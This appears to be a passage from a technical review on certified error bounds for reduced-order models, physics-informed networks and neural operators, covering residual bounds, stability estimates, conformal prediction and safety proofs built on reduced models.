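For a rod of length 1 with fixed temperatures at both ends, we can check in a few lines that a small loss forces a small error in the temperature. Let $\rho_1=\hat\sigma-p\hat u'$ and $\rho_2=\hat\sigma'+f$ be the two mismatches, and let $e=u-\hat u$. Substituting the exact equations and integrating by parts gives

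$$\int_0^1p\,(e')^2dx=\int_0^1\rho_1e'\,dx+\int_0^1\rho_2\,e\,dx .$$

Since $e$ vanishes at both ends, $\|e\|\le\|e'\|/\pi$, and therefore

$$\|e'\|\le\frac{\|\rho_1\|+\|\rho_2\|/\pi}{p_{\min}} .$$

The smallest conductivity $p_{\min}$ is again the stability constant. Yano's balanced heat flows are the special case $\rho_2=0$. For the uniformly heated rod with two finite elements and the flow $q=x-0.4$, the bound on $\|e'\|$ is 0.176 and the true value is 0.144. As in Yano's and Zhang's methods, the error is measured against the exact solution, so it includes the discretisation error.

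This argument requires exact boundary values and a flux without jumps between elements, which a general neural operator does not provide. Qiu and colleagues obtain both from a reduced basis. They first solve two auxiliary problems that account for the given boundary temperatures and fluxes. The remaining snapshots have zero boundary values and a flux with a continuous normal component, as does every linear combination of them. A network then maps an image of the conductivity field to the coefficients of these snapshots. They call this method a reduced basis neural operator.

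Training uses one small matrix per conductivity field, so evaluating the loss for a basis of $r$ functions takes on the order of $r^2$ operations. The method needs 500 to 1,000 full-order solutions to build the basis, but none as training targets.

They compared it with two standard networks trained on full-order solutions. PCA-Net maps the principal components of the input to those of the solution, and the Fourier neural operator (FNO) processes the input's spatial frequencies. The test problems were heat conduction through a square with 16 blocks whose conductivities range from 0.1 to 10, water flow through ground of random permeability, and an elastic body clamped at one end. The table gives the average relative errors on 500 test cases, first for the solution and flux themselves and then in the stronger norm that includes derivatives:

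| Problem | Norm | PCA-Net | FNO | Reduced basis neural operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Values only | 12.7% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Heat | With derivatives | 33.2% | 14.6% | 1.9% |
| Ground water | Values only | 17.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| Ground water | With derivatives | 11.3% | 16.0% | 1.2% |
| Elasticity | Values only | 13.4% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Elasticity | With derivatives | 32.7% | 43.0% | 3.9% |

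The Fourier neural operator predicts values more accurately, but its errors in the stronger norm are 8 to 13 times larger. Part of this difference comes from the training objectives, since each method did best in the norm closest to its own loss. The two standard networks also return values at grid points, which must be interpolated before differentiation.

On the test cases, the ratio of the true error to $\sqrt{\mathcal L}$ was close to 1, so $\sqrt{\mathcal L}$ is a good error estimate, but it becomes a certified bound only when divided by a proven stability constant. In a coarse finite element model of the elastic body, the average squared error was 0.028 and the average loss was 0.0065, so $\sqrt{\mathcal L}$ would have understated the error by a factor of about two. For the groundwater problem, the only limit known in advance is that the permeability exceeds 0.01, and dividing by 0.01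 would make the bound very loose. The smallest permeability in the given field is easy to find and would usually give a much tighter bound.

Checking a new query takes longer when its conductivity field is outside the training set, because the small matrix depends on the field and the software must first assemble the full-size matrix. Assembly took 0.22 seconds in the heat problem and 1.41 seconds in the elasticity problem, compared with 1.76 and 3.22 seconds for a full-order solve. Because of this step, the check does not meet the usual requirement that online work be independent of the full-order model's size. Precomputed terms could avoid the assembly when the conductivity has an affine form, as in the 16-block problem.

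Qiu and colleagues also prove a bound on the *average* error over the parameter distribution. The bound holds with high probability over the choice of training samples, but it is meaningful only when the number of samples exceeds the network's pseudo-dimension, a measure of capacity that typically grows with the number of weights.

### Small errors with large residuals

A network with fairly small errors can still fail the certificate. Damircheli's projected models for option prices passed on almost every query, but the certificate rejected all the networks Damircheli trained to predict the coefficients. The tolerance was 0.00118, which corresponds to an error of one cent in the price.

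| Network | Median true error | Median error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to match coefficients | 0.08 | 12 |
| Trained with an added residual penalty | 0.46 | 1.26 |
| Predicts weights for smooth patterns in time | 0.014 to 0.016 | 0.054 to 0.058 |

The first network's bound is 150 times its error because its predictions jitter from one time step to the next. The residual contains the change over each step divided by the length of the step. With 240 steps in a year, an error that alternates between $+0.001$ and $-0.001$ contributes $0.002\times240=0.48$ to the size of the residual. Most of this jitter cancels in the solution but not in the bound, which adds up the sizes of the residuals regardless of sign.

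The residual penalty made the predictions smoother but less accurate. A user who sees only the bounds would choose the network trained with the penalty, although its true error is more than five times larger. Building the solution from smooth patterns in time reduced both the error and the bound, but the bound was still 46 to 49 times the tolerance.

The networks predicted coefficients for 48 basis functions. Even a perfect prediction would have failed certification, because the full-order solution projected onto that basis had an error bound of 0.0032, which was too large to pass. The best network's bound was about 17 times larger than this, so the small basis explains only part of the failure. With 80 basis functions, the projected model passed on all 30 validation queries.

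On a coarser grid, rounding the predicted coefficients to single precision was enough to produce error bounds of about 0.001, almost the whole tolerance, so Damircheli ran the networks in double precision.

Rejecting a prediction took a few milliseconds, but the software then had to compute a full-order solution, so using the network took 7% longer than solving the equations directly. Preparing the networks took about 27,000 seconds, and preparing the projected model took about 1,500. The room problem, with its 98% acceptance rate, used different equations, norms and tolerances, so the two results do not contradict each other.

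Damircheli also tested the projected model with 80 basis functions on 264 queries outside the parameter range used to build it. The model met the one-cent tolerance on 210 queries and missed it on 54. The certificate accepted 193 of the 210 accurate answers and none of the 54 inaccurate ones. Rejecting every query outside the training range would also have excluded the inaccurate answers, but it would have excluded all 210 accurate ones too.

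### Decoders in place of a linear basis

The Kolmogorov $n$-width still limits a network that predicts coefficients for a linear basis. A *decoder* avoids this limit by using a nonlinear function $g$ to turn a few numbers $z$ into a full solution $\hat u=g(z)$. For the front moving along a pipe, $g$ can place a sharp step at position $z$. Researchers usually train the decoder as half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks whose other half compresses each snapshot to $z$.

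Kernel methods can compress solutions nonlinearly too. In *Non intrusive reduced order modeling of parametrized PDEs by kernel POD* (2021), a kernel version of POD needed at least ten times fewer modes than ordinary POD for the same tolerance. The network that predicted the modes also had lower measured (not certified) errors, by a factor of about 1.2 for a wave equation and about 10 for flow in a cavity with a moving lid.

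Lee and Carlberg (2020), in *Model reduction of dynamical systems on nonlinear manifolds using deep convolutional autoencoders*, kept the equations in the online stage. At each time step, one version of their method searches for the $z$ whose decoded solution has the smallest residual. On problems dominated by transport, this was more accurate than the best linear basis of the same size. They also derived error bounds, which use a Lipschitz constant $\kappa$. If the full-order model is $\dot x=F(x)$, then $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which $F$ can magnify the difference between two states. For the backward Euler method, subtracting the reduced equation from the full one gives

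$$\|e_k\|\le\frac{\|e_{k-1}\|+\|r_k\|}{1-\kappa\,\Delta t},\qquad\text{provided that }\kappa\,\Delta t<1 .$$

This constant makes the bound extremely loose for stiff problems. For heat conduction along a rod of length 1 with 100 grid cells, $\kappa$ is about 40,000. With time steps of 0.00001, the bound multiplies every earlier error by 1.67 at each step, or by about $10^{22}$ over 100 steps. Conduction actually makes the errors shrink. Refining the grid increases $\kappa$ further.

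This happens because $\kappa$ does not distinguish damping from growth. Coercivity constants and space-time inf-sup constants do, and bounds based on them also apply to a decoder's output. These bounds solve the problem for heat conduction. But decoders are most useful for flows with moving fronts and shocks, where the equations are often nonlinear and tight stability constants are much harder to prove.

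The residual is also difficult to compute, because a decoder's output is not a linear combination of fixed functions and so the fast online formula does not apply. In general, the software has to evaluate the decoder and the equations at every grid point. Evaluating them at only some of the points is faster but does not by itself give a guaranteed bound.

One compromise has the decoder produce coefficients for a large linear basis, as in Fresca and Manzoni's POD-DL-ROM method (2022). The fast formula then works again for linear equations with affine parameter dependence, but the $n$-width limit applies again to the large basis. The moving front needs at least 625 basis functions for an error of 0.01. With two affine terms, computing one residual norm would then take about 1.6 million operations, far more than advancing the original 1,000-cell model by one step.

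## 2022 to 2026: error bounds for neural solvers and neural operators

Many learned surrogates use no reduced basis. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and a time and returns the solution there. It is trained to minimise the equation's residual at a finite set of sample points. A neural operator takes an input function, such as a forcing field, and returns a solution function. As with a decoder, the fast formula for the residual norm does not apply.

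Certifying such a network takes two steps. The first bounds the residual at every point of the domain, including the points between samples. The second uses a stability estimate for the equation to turn that bound into an error bound. By late 2026 the first step worked well on small networks, but the second could lose a lot of accuracy. In four tests from November 2026, the final error bounds ranged from about 5 to 26,000 times the true error.

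### Bounding the residual between sample points

A small training loss does not by itself bound a neural solver's error. Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, prove that finitely many residual samples cannot certify the solution's value at any other point. Suppose we test a guess for the temperature of a rod of length 1 by computing the residual of a second-order equation at $x=0,\,0.1,\,0.2$ and so on. Adding $\beta\sin^3(10\pi x)$ to the guess changes neither its value nor its first two derivatives at those points, so every sampled residual stays the same. But at $x=0.05$ the guess changes by $\beta$, which can be as large as we like.

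A particular trained network may be unable to produce such a function, but proving this requires using its weights. Researchers who study network verification developed *interval bound propagation* for this purpose. It starts with a range for the inputs and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. Take the two-unit network

$$y=\max(0,\,x+1)-\max(0,\,x),\qquad 0\le x\le1 .$$

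The first unit lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts $y$ between 0 and 2. In fact $y$ is always 1. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately and ignores that both depend on the same $x$.

Linear bound propagation, best known from the CROWN method, keeps that dependence by bounding each unit above and below by linear functions of the input. In the example, both units are already linear on the given range, and subtracting them gives exactly 1. If $x$ could vary from $-1$ to 1, the second unit would bend at zero, and CROWN could bound it above by the line $(x+1)/2$ and below by 0. Splitting the input range into smaller cells tightens the bounds in either method.

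A residual also contains derivatives of the network's output. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient error certification for physics-informed neural networks*, extended CROWN to derivatives. For a unit $y=\sigma(z)$ with a smooth activation $\sigma$, the chain rule gives

$$y'=\sigma'(z)\,z',\qquad y''=\sigma''(z)\,(z')^2+\sigma'(z)\,z'' ,$$

so ranges for $z$, $z'$ and $z''$ give ranges for $y'$ and $y''$. Since a PINN's inputs are the coordinates themselves, the whole domain serves as the input range. The result is a bound on the residual, the boundary error and the initial error that holds everywhere.

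**Neural operators.** A Fourier neural operator contains layers that integrate over the whole domain. Software replaces each integral with a sum over grid points, and standard verification tools bound only that sum. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, give an example of what this can miss. Their operator keeps the mean of its input, halves the slowest wave and removes everything else, so the input $\sin(2\pi x)$ produces $\tfrac12\sin(2\pi x)$. Now add

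$$0.1\,\big(1-\cos(16\pi x)\big)$$

to the input. On a grid of eight points this addition is zero at every point, and a tool that uses only the grid finds no change in the output. But the addition has a mean of 0.1, so the operator's true output rises by 0.1 everywhere.

Their method therefore computes bounds that also hold between grid points. In one dimension, it divides the domain into cells. For each layer, it bounds the value at one point in each cell and the slope throughout that cell, which together bound the function across the cell. It also adds a proven error allowance to every numerical integral. For its two-point rule on the unit interval, the allowance is at most 0.128 times the cell width times the steepest slope of the integrand, or about $10^{-7}$ times that slope with a million cells. With smooth activations, higher-order rules converge much faster.

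Hsiang and colleagues first bounded how much a network's output can change when its input changes by up to 0.001 at each point. In four test problems, their best bounds were 1.4 to 7.5 times the largest spread they found by random sampling. Running CROWN on whole functions takes too long in two dimensions, so there they tracked how the function slopes across each cell and how the output responds linearly to the input change, which let opposite effects cancel. Either refinement alone tightened the bound by a factor of about three at most, but together they tightened it by a factor of more than 200.

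Such a bound measures robustness rather than accuracy. For example, a network that returns zero for every input is perfectly robust but can be inaccurate. To check accuracy, Hsiang and colleagues fixed the input and bounded the residual of the network's prediction. This is easier because the calculation doesn't have to propagate a range of inputs through the layers.

### From residual to error

The stability estimate depends on the equation. For $-u''=a$ on the unit interval, suppose the residual is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere and the prediction is off by at most $\delta$ at the two ends. The error $e$ satisfies $-e''=r$ up to sign. The functions

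$$\delta+\tfrac12\varepsilon\,x(1-x)\pm e$$

are non-negative at both ends, and their second derivatives are never positive. A function with these properties cannot dip below zero in between, so $|e|\le\delta+\varepsilon/8$. For one trained network, Hsiang and colleagues certified $\varepsilon=0.1105$ and $\delta=0.0024$, which bounds the error by 0.0162. The true error was 0.0031.

For time-dependent problems, Hillebrecht and Unger had derived bounds for PINNs in 2022. If $r(s)$ is the residual at time $s$, then

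$$\|e(t)\|\;\le\;Me^{\omega t}\,\|e(0)\|+\int_0^tMe^{\omega(t-s)}\,\|r(s)\|\,ds ,$$

where $M$ and $\omega$ limit how fast the equation can amplify a disturbance. In their first paper, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, treat ordinary differential equations, with $M=1$ and $\omega$ equal to the Lipschitz constant. The proof makes no use of the network's architecture or training data.

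A second paper with the same main title, by Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), extends the bound to partial differential equations; a journal version followed in 2025. If the network satisfies the boundary conditions only approximately, the bound gains a term that grows with the boundary error. In a heat conduction test, using the known decay rate of heat made the bound 2.25 times tighter than assuming only that disturbances do not grow. In a test with a shape drifting across a square, Hillebrecht and Unger trained the network on times 0 to 4 and evaluated it up to time 8. The error grew after time 4, but the bound stayed above it.

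The weak point of these bounds is that their constants are sometimes estimated without proof. For ordinary differential equations, Hillebrecht and Unger suggest estimating the Lipschitz constant from the training points, but warn that using too few points can underestimate it and invalidate the bound. For the Klein–Gordon equation, which describes a type of wave, they estimated $M\approx164$ by applying the equation to random inputs and recording the largest amplification. This gives only a lower bound on $M$, and certifying the error bound requires a proven upper bound.

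They also state that for a linear system with a diagonalisable matrix, one can take $M=1$ and set $\omega$ to the largest real part of any eigenvalue. In ordinary vector length, this is true only if the eigenvectors are perpendicular. For example, the system $e_1'=-e_1+4e_2$, $e_2'=-2e_2$ has eigenvalues $-1$ and $-2$. An initial error of $(0,1)$ becomes $(1,\,0.25)$ at time 0.69, which has length 1.03, but the formula gives a bound of 0.5.

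For a Navier–Stokes flow, the bound was about 100 times the true error. It was also not strictly rigorous, because the theory requires a velocity field that conserves volume exactly, and the network's field did so only approximately.

### Tight residuals and loose error bounds

Hsiang and colleagues applied both steps to four neural operators. The first three rows of the table give the largest error at any point. The last row gives the $L^2$ norm of the error, which is the square root of the integral of the squared error.

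| Equation | Residual bound | Uncertainty in residual | Certified error bound | Reference error | Effectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.1105 | 0.01% | 0.0162 | 0.0031 | 5.2 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.935 | 0.04% | 0.372 | 0.0049 | 76 |
| Helmholtz, near resonance | 0.283 | 0.2% | 18.0 | 0.0007 | 26,000 |
| Burgers | 0.270 | 1.3% | 1.02 | 0.0024 | 430 |

The third column gives the gap between the certified upper and lower limits on the residual. These gaps are at most 1.3%, so nearly all the looseness in the error bounds comes from the stability estimates, not the first step.

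The Helmholtz equation used earlier for sound in a tube, $-u''-\kappa^2u=a$, is now posed on a periodic unit interval with $\kappa^2=(8\pi)^2-0.02$, just below a resonance. If the residual has the resonant shape, a wave with four periods, the error is the residual divided by 0.02. For a wave with any other number of periods, the divisor is at least 276 in magnitude. The residual's $L^2$ norm is 0.118. An $L^2$ error bound based on this norm alone must cover the case where the residual is entirely resonant, so the bound is $0.118/0.02=5.9$.

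The true $L^2$ error is 0.00028, so the resonant part of the residual is at most $0.02\times0.00028$, or about one part in 20,000 of the whole residual. A certificate that bounded this part separately could be far tighter, but to be useful it would have to estimate that part to within about 0.00001. The bound in the two-unknown example also did not account for the residual's direction.

For the two-dimensional Poisson equation, small ripples in the prediction are a likely cause of the loose error bound. A ripple of height 0.0007 with ten waves across the unit square produces a residual of about 2.8, because taking two derivatives multiplies its height by nearly 4,000. The stability estimate has to allow for a residual of that size with the same sign everywhere. Hsiang and colleagues use a constant of 0.125, and replacing it with the best possible value for a unit square, about 0.074, would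 help little.

The Burgers bound comes from an energy estimate and grows exponentially with time. At the certified growth rates, which range from 1.5 to 9.6, the initial error of 0.0023 could grow by a factor of up to 105 over the whole time interval.

Each check took between 29 seconds and 9 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. A conventional solver can solve a one-dimensional Poisson problem in a small fraction of a second, so for equations this simple, checking a network takes longer than solving the problem directly. The bounds also don't account for floating-point rounding, which Hsiang and colleagues leave to future work.

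### Sharper stability estimates

**Growth in distance.** The Lipschitz constant has the same weakness here as in the bound for decoders: it does not distinguish damping from growth. Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, use a one-sided constant $\mu$ that measures only how fast two states can move apart:

$$\big(f(x)-f(y)\big)\cdot(x-y)\;\le\;\mu\,\|x-y\|^2 .$$

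The test system rotates points in the plane around the origin at 6 radians per unit of time while moving them slowly outward. The rotation does not change the distance between any two points, so it leaves $\mu$ unchanged, but it adds 6 to the value used for the Lipschitz constant. After one unit of time, the true error was 0.039, the one-sided bound was 0.060, and the Lipschitz bound was 22.7.

They also derive a lower bound on the error, which was 0.033 in this test. A lower bound above the tolerance proves that the prediction is too inaccurate, whereas an upper bound above the tolerance could just mean that the bound is loose. They compute the lower bound by multiplying the initial error by the slowest possible growth and subtracting the largest possible effect of the residual. It therefore gives no information when the network matches the initial state exactly, as many PINNs do by construction.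 For linear systems, they recover a useful lower bound by tracking the residual's sign in each coordinate. For nonlinear systems, both bounds apply only while the true and predicted solutions stay inside the region where the constants hold.

The ripples in the Poisson example loosen the bound less if we measure the residual in its dual norm, as the reduced basis method does. For the Poisson equation with exact boundary values, this norm equals the energy error, so the bound is exact. But computing the norm for a neural network requires solving a new equation on the domain for each prediction. This is difficult when the domain is awkward to mesh, which is often why people choose a network.

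Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks*, bound the dual norm of the residual without meshing the domain. This norm is the largest response of the residual to any test function of unit size. They place the domain inside a simple box, where fast solvers are available, and choose another simple shape that fits inside the domain. Test functions on the inner shape are a subset of those on the domain, which gives a lower bound. Test functions on the box include all those on the domain, extended by zero, which gives an upper bound.

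The upper bound requires extending the residual to test functions that do not vanish outside the domain. Any extension gives a valid bound, but a poor one can make it much too large. The best extension adds no overestimation, but computing it exactly would require resolving the complicated boundary after all. Ernst and colleagues approximate it by solving an equation on the box with a heavy penalty outside the domain. For steady diffusion problems, they prove that this approximation increases the dual norm by at most a fixed factor, regardless of the size of the penalty.

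The method uses only the network's values at chosen points, but it still needs the equation's stability constant. A solver on the box uses finitely many test functions, which can only underestimate the norm of the extended residual, so a complete proof must also bound this discretisation error.

**Values at single points.** A bound on the energy error says little about the temperature at one point, because in two or more dimensions a very narrow spike can be tall and still contain little energy. Anwer and colleagues obtain pointwise intervals by requiring the network to output the nodal values $U$ of a finite element model $AU=b$. Let $\ell$ be the vector that picks out the value at the chosen point, and let $g$ solve the adjoint equation $A^{\mathsf T}g=\ell$. The error at that point, relative to the finite element solution, is exactly

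$$\ell^{\mathsf T}(A^{-1}b-U)=g^{\mathsf T}(b-AU).$$

In the two-unknown example, the guess $(0.99,\,1)$ had a residual of $(0.01,\,0)$. The adjoint vectors for the two entries are $(1,0)$ and $(0,100)$, which give errors of exactly 0.01 and 0. The norm-based bound guaranteed only that the error was at most 1.

With an exact adjoint, adding the computed error to the prediction recovers the finite element solution, so the network contributes nothing. Anwer and colleagues therefore claim no advantage over a direct solve for a single linear problem. The method can be worthwhile when one adjoint serves many different loads, or when an approximate adjoint is enough. Extending the interval to the exact solution of the differential equation requires a further bound on the finite element error. Anwer and colleagues make that step fully computable for a class of one-dimensional reaction–diffusion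 equations.

### Chaotic flows and weather forecasts

Neural operators often predict the state a short time ahead and then take their own output as the next input. Hsiang and colleagues tested 25 such steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional model of chaos. The certified residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps. Between steps 9 and 11, the predicted field developed sharp features and the residual rose from around 10 to around 100,000. The upper and lower limits on the largest residual stayed within 4% of each other throughout, so the jump came from the network, not from loose bounds. The field's amplitude still looked moderate, so a user watching only the predictions could have missed the failure.

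They give no useful error bound for this equation. Its energy estimate allows disturbances to grow exponentially at a rate of at least 25 per unit of time. By time 0.8, when the residuals were still fairly small, this allows growth by a factor of at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. A sharper estimate could remove only part of this growth, because the system is chaotic.

Their largest test was a pretrained weather model with 572.5 million parameters, which predicts 73 atmospheric variables six hours ahead on a quarter-degree grid. They bounded the highest temperature it predicted anywhere in a rectangle covering California for the afternoon of 15 July 2023. The bound was 47.240°C, and the highest value at the sampled points was 47.194°C. The computation took 3.64 hours on one GPU.

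This number bounds the model's output, but not its error relative to the real temperature or even to a conventional weather simulation. The network learned from historical data, and no closed-form equation describes the map it is meant to reproduce, so there is no residual from which to derive an error bound. The input was also known only at grid points, so Hsiang and colleagues had to choose a smooth function through the data, and the certificate applies to that function.

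The weather test used a single fixed input. If the input can vary, the bounds loosen exponentially with the number of layers, so Hsiang and colleagues did not certify the robustness of this eight-layer model.

### Learned approximations as a step in a proof

Mathematicians use the same two steps, a residual bound and a stability estimate, to prove that a differential equation has a solution of a certain kind. They compute an approximate solution, which can come from a neural network, then bound its residual with interval arithmetic and prove a stability estimate for the linearised equation. Finally, they apply a fixed-point argument like the existence test for the Navier–Stokes equations.

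The best-known application concerns the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that its velocity gradients become infinite in a finite time. One way to show this is to find a self-similar solution, which keeps its shape while shrinking towards a point. Rescaling space and time turns the search into a steady problem in which both the shape and the rate of shrinking are unknown. Wang, Lai, Gómez-Serrano and Buckmaster (2023), in *Asymptotic Self-Similar Blow-Up Profile for Three-Dimensional Axisymmetric Euler Equations Using Neural Networks*, trained a PINN to approximate both for flow inside a cylinder, but did not prove blow-up. Chen and Hou separately proved that such a flow blows up, using a computer-assisted argument built on an approximate shape from conventional numerical methods.

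*Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, published in September 2025 by an extended team that included researchers at Google DeepMind, reports several families of unstable singularities for equations of porous flow and for a close relative of the Euler equations. The slightest disturbance drives the flow away from these solutions, so an ordinary simulation that steps forward in time will not find them. For some of the solutions, the residuals were near the limit of double-precision arithmetic, and the team considered this accurate enough to start a computer-assisted proof.

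Proofs of this kind avoid the main practical difficulty of certified surrogates, which is computing a new certificate for every query, preferably within milliseconds. A proof requires a certificate for only one approximate solution, so a mathematician can spend months deriving a stability estimate for it and train the network until the residual is small enough for that estimate.

Jonathan Gorard's BEACONS project (2026), short for "Bounded-Error, Algebraically-Composable Neural Solvers", tries to prove an error bound before anyone queries the solver. It first uses theory to determine how smooth the solution is. For example, if a substance is carried along at constant speed $c$, its concentration at time $t$ is the initial concentration shifted by $ct$, so it stays as smooth as it was at the start, even far outside the training data. Smoothness limits how badly a simple network can approximate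 the solution. If a one-layer network joins points a distance $h$ apart with straight lines, its error is at most $h^2/8$ times the largest second derivative. BEACONS combines such networks into deeper ones and uses an automated theorem prover to produce a certificate that software can check. The approach requires knowing a lot about the solution in advance, which is easier when quantities move along known paths than in turbulent flow.

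### Conformal prediction

When no stability estimate is available, or the only one is too loose to be useful, conformal prediction can still give error bars for a surrogate, without relying on properties of the equation or the network. It needs a set of test cases with known solutions. For each case, it computes a score by dividing the surrogate's true error by a rough prediction of that error, perhaps from a second network. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the test cases, its score is equally likely to fall in any position in the ranking of all the scores. With 99 test cases there are 100 positions, so the new score has at least a 90% probability of being no larger than the 90th smallest test score. Multiplying that test score by the new case's predicted error gives the error bar.

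Hsiang and colleagues describe a method by Ma, Pitt and colleagues (2024) that sets the width of a band so that, for most input functions, it is guaranteed to contain the true solution field over most of the domain. The band could be set, for example, to contain the solution over at least 98% of the domain for 95% of inputs. Even for those inputs, the highest temperature could lie in the part of the domain, up to 2%, that the band misses.

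Conformal error bars can be far narrower than certified bounds because they are based on the surrogate's actual errors. The near-resonant Helmholtz network had an error of 0.0007 and a certified bound of 18. If that error is typical, the error bars would be on the order of 0.001.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over queries. If the error bars are wrong for the 8% of queries close to a resonance and right for the rest, a 90% guarantee still holds, but a user with one of those queries has no warning. The guarantee also no longer holds when new queries come from a different distribution, as in Dovelos's test outside the training range. An optimiser can cause such a shift because it searches for inputs with unusually good predicted results, some of which look good only because the surrogate is wrong there. A certificate computed for each query remains valid in these cases.

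## 2004 to 2026: proving a full system safe from its reduced model

An error bound can turn a calculation on a reduced model into a safety proof for the full-order model. Suppose a component's temperature must stay below 100°C, the reduced model never predicts more than 92°C, and its error is certified to be at most 5°C. The full model's temperature then never exceeds 97°C, so the component is safe in the full model. If the error bound were 10°C, the full model's temperature could be as high as 102°C as far as the bound shows, so the calculation would not prove safety, even if the true error were tiny. The same reasoning can prove a failure if the reduced model reaches 107°C and the error bound is 5°C, because the full model must then reach at least 102°C.

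Engineers usually subtract the error bound from the limit, which they call tightening the constraint. If the limit is 100°C and the error bound is 5°C, they require the reduced model to stay below 95°C.

A safety proof has to cover every possible starting state and input, not just one query. Verification software therefore computes a reachable set, a region that contains every state the system can reach. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. In 2004, Zhi Han and Bruce Krogh used reduced models to make it manageable.

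### When a reduced model is a sound abstraction

A simpler model is a *sound abstraction* of a system if the safety of the model implies the safety of the system. Some AI safety proposals also require this property of models of the physical world. A reduced model's trajectories differ from those of the full model, so it is sound only if it comes with a proven bound on that difference, for all permitted starting states and inputs and at every moment.

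Antoine Girard and George Pappas made this precise in 2007 for linear systems with constraints. Two systems are *approximately bisimilar* with precision $\delta$ if we can pair up their states so that:

1. The outputs of paired states differ by at most $\delta$.
2. However the full system moves, the reduced system can move so that their states stay paired.
3. The same is true with the two systems exchanged.

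For example, two identical water tanks have temperatures $x_1$ and $x_2$ that follow $\dot x_i=u-x_i$, where $u$ is the heating, and the output is their average temperature. The reduced model is a single tank, $\dot z=u-z$. If the real tanks can start anywhere between 20 and 21 degrees and the reduced model starts at 20.5, the outputs differ by at most 0.5 at first, and the difference then shrinks. Pairing all states whose outputs differ by at most 0.5 satisfies the three conditions, so $\delta=0.5$.

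If every permitted starting state of the full system has a partner in the reduced system, every output trajectory of the full system stays within $\delta$ of a reduced one. We can then prove the full system safe by enlarging the unsafe region by $\delta$ and showing that the reduced system never enters the enlarged region. The third condition matters only for proving that a system is unsafe.

Balanced truncation does not provide such a $\delta$ directly, because its error bound assumes a start at rest and does not limit brief spikes.

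### A bound for starting states and inputs

Tran and colleagues turn balanced truncation into a sound abstraction by splitting the error into two parts. One comes from the starting state when there is no input, and the other from the input when the system starts at rest. Because the system is linear, the total error is the sum of the two.

**The starting state.** In balanced coordinates, the state vector never gets longer while the input is off. To see this, let $S=A+A^{\mathsf T}$ and add the two Lyapunov equations:

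$$S\Sigma+\Sigma S=-(BB^{\mathsf T}+C^{\mathsf T}C).$$

If $v$ is an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $s$, multiplying by $v$ on both sides gives $2s\,v^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v\le0$, so $s\le0$. The squared length of the state changes at the rate $x^{\mathsf T}Sx$, which is therefore never positive. The reduced model is balanced too, so the same holds for its state. The error in one output is then at most the length of the starting states, stacked into one vector $\bar x(0)$, times the length of the row $\bar C_i$ that subtracts one model's output from the other's:

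$$|e_1(t)|\le\|\bar C_i\|\,\max\|\bar x(0)\| .$$

(The printed theorem squares the first factor, which makes the bound too small if that factor is below 1. The proof gives the form above.) This bound takes little computation but is loose when the system starts far from zero. Tran and colleagues also give a tighter bound that requires solving an optimisation problem, but the optimisation timed out on their two largest systems.

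**The input.** If $k$ states remain, the second part of the error satisfies

$$|e_2(t)|\le2\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}(2j-1)\,\sigma_j\;\max|u| .$$

In the earlier four-state example, with Hankel singular values 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and two states kept, this gives $2\times(5\times0.01+7\times0.001)=0.114$ per unit of input, compared with 0.022 for the bound on accumulated error. The weights $2j-1$ make the gap much larger for large systems. In a model with 270 states, the smallest singular value has weight 539.

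Simulation gives a much tighter bound. We can apply a very short pulse to the input, record the difference between the two outputs, and integrate its absolute value over time. For a single input that stays between -1 and 1, this integral is the largest error that can occur. But the simulation has numerical errors, so Tran and colleagues suggest enlarging the result by a percentage to cover them. The proof then depends on the assumed percentage being large enough.

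With a total error bound $\delta_j$ for each output, a safety requirement $\sum_j a_jy_j\le b$ on the full model becomes

$$\sum_ja_jy_{r,j}\;\le\;b-\sum_j|a_j|\,\delta_j$$

on the reduced model. If the check is inconclusive, the procedure adds one state to the reduced model and tries again.

Tran and colleagues ran the checks on a laptop with SpaceEx, a program that computes reachable sets for linear systems. Each check covered 20 seconds of operation, and they stopped any run that exceeded two hours. The times for the reduced models include computing the reduced model and its error bound:

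| System | Full states | Reduced states | Time, full model | Time, reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 28 | 10 | 287 s | 81 s |
| Building | 48 | 6 | 893 s | 44 s |
| Differential equation | 84 | 6 | over 2 hours | 402 s |
| Space station component | 270 | 10 | over 2 hours | 85 s |
| Standard test model | 1,006 | 10 | over 2 hours | 83 s |

SpaceEx computes a region that may be larger than the true reachable set, so it can prove that a system is safe but not that it is unsafe.

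The theoretical bounds were often too loose to prove safety. In the space station model, for example, one output must stay within 0.0005 of zero, but the theoretical bound on the input error was 1.7, which is 3,400 times that limit. Simulation gave 0.00009 instead. Subtracting this and 0.00021 for the starting state from the original limit left 0.0002, and the reduced model stayed within it. The space station result is not fully proven, because the bound on the input error came from simulation.

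Two older methods did worse on large systems. Han and Krogh found the starting-state error by simulating both models from every corner of the set of starting states. The error depends linearly on the starting state, so the worst case is at a corner, but a box in 270 dimensions has $2^{270}$ corners, too many to simulate. Girard and Pappas's software avoids these simulations by optimising over matrices. For the ten-state helicopter model, it gave a bound of 160 because the matrices were close to singular, which spoiled the optimisation. Tran and colleagues combined their tighter starting-state bound with simulation and got bounds of 0.03 and 0.053 for the model's two outputs.

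### Designing a controller on the reduced model

So far the full and reduced models have received the same input. An engineer may instead want to design a controller on the reduced model and then use it on the full system. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that reduced-order techniques allow classical methods of proving a controller safe to work in higher dimensions, but require more design effort.

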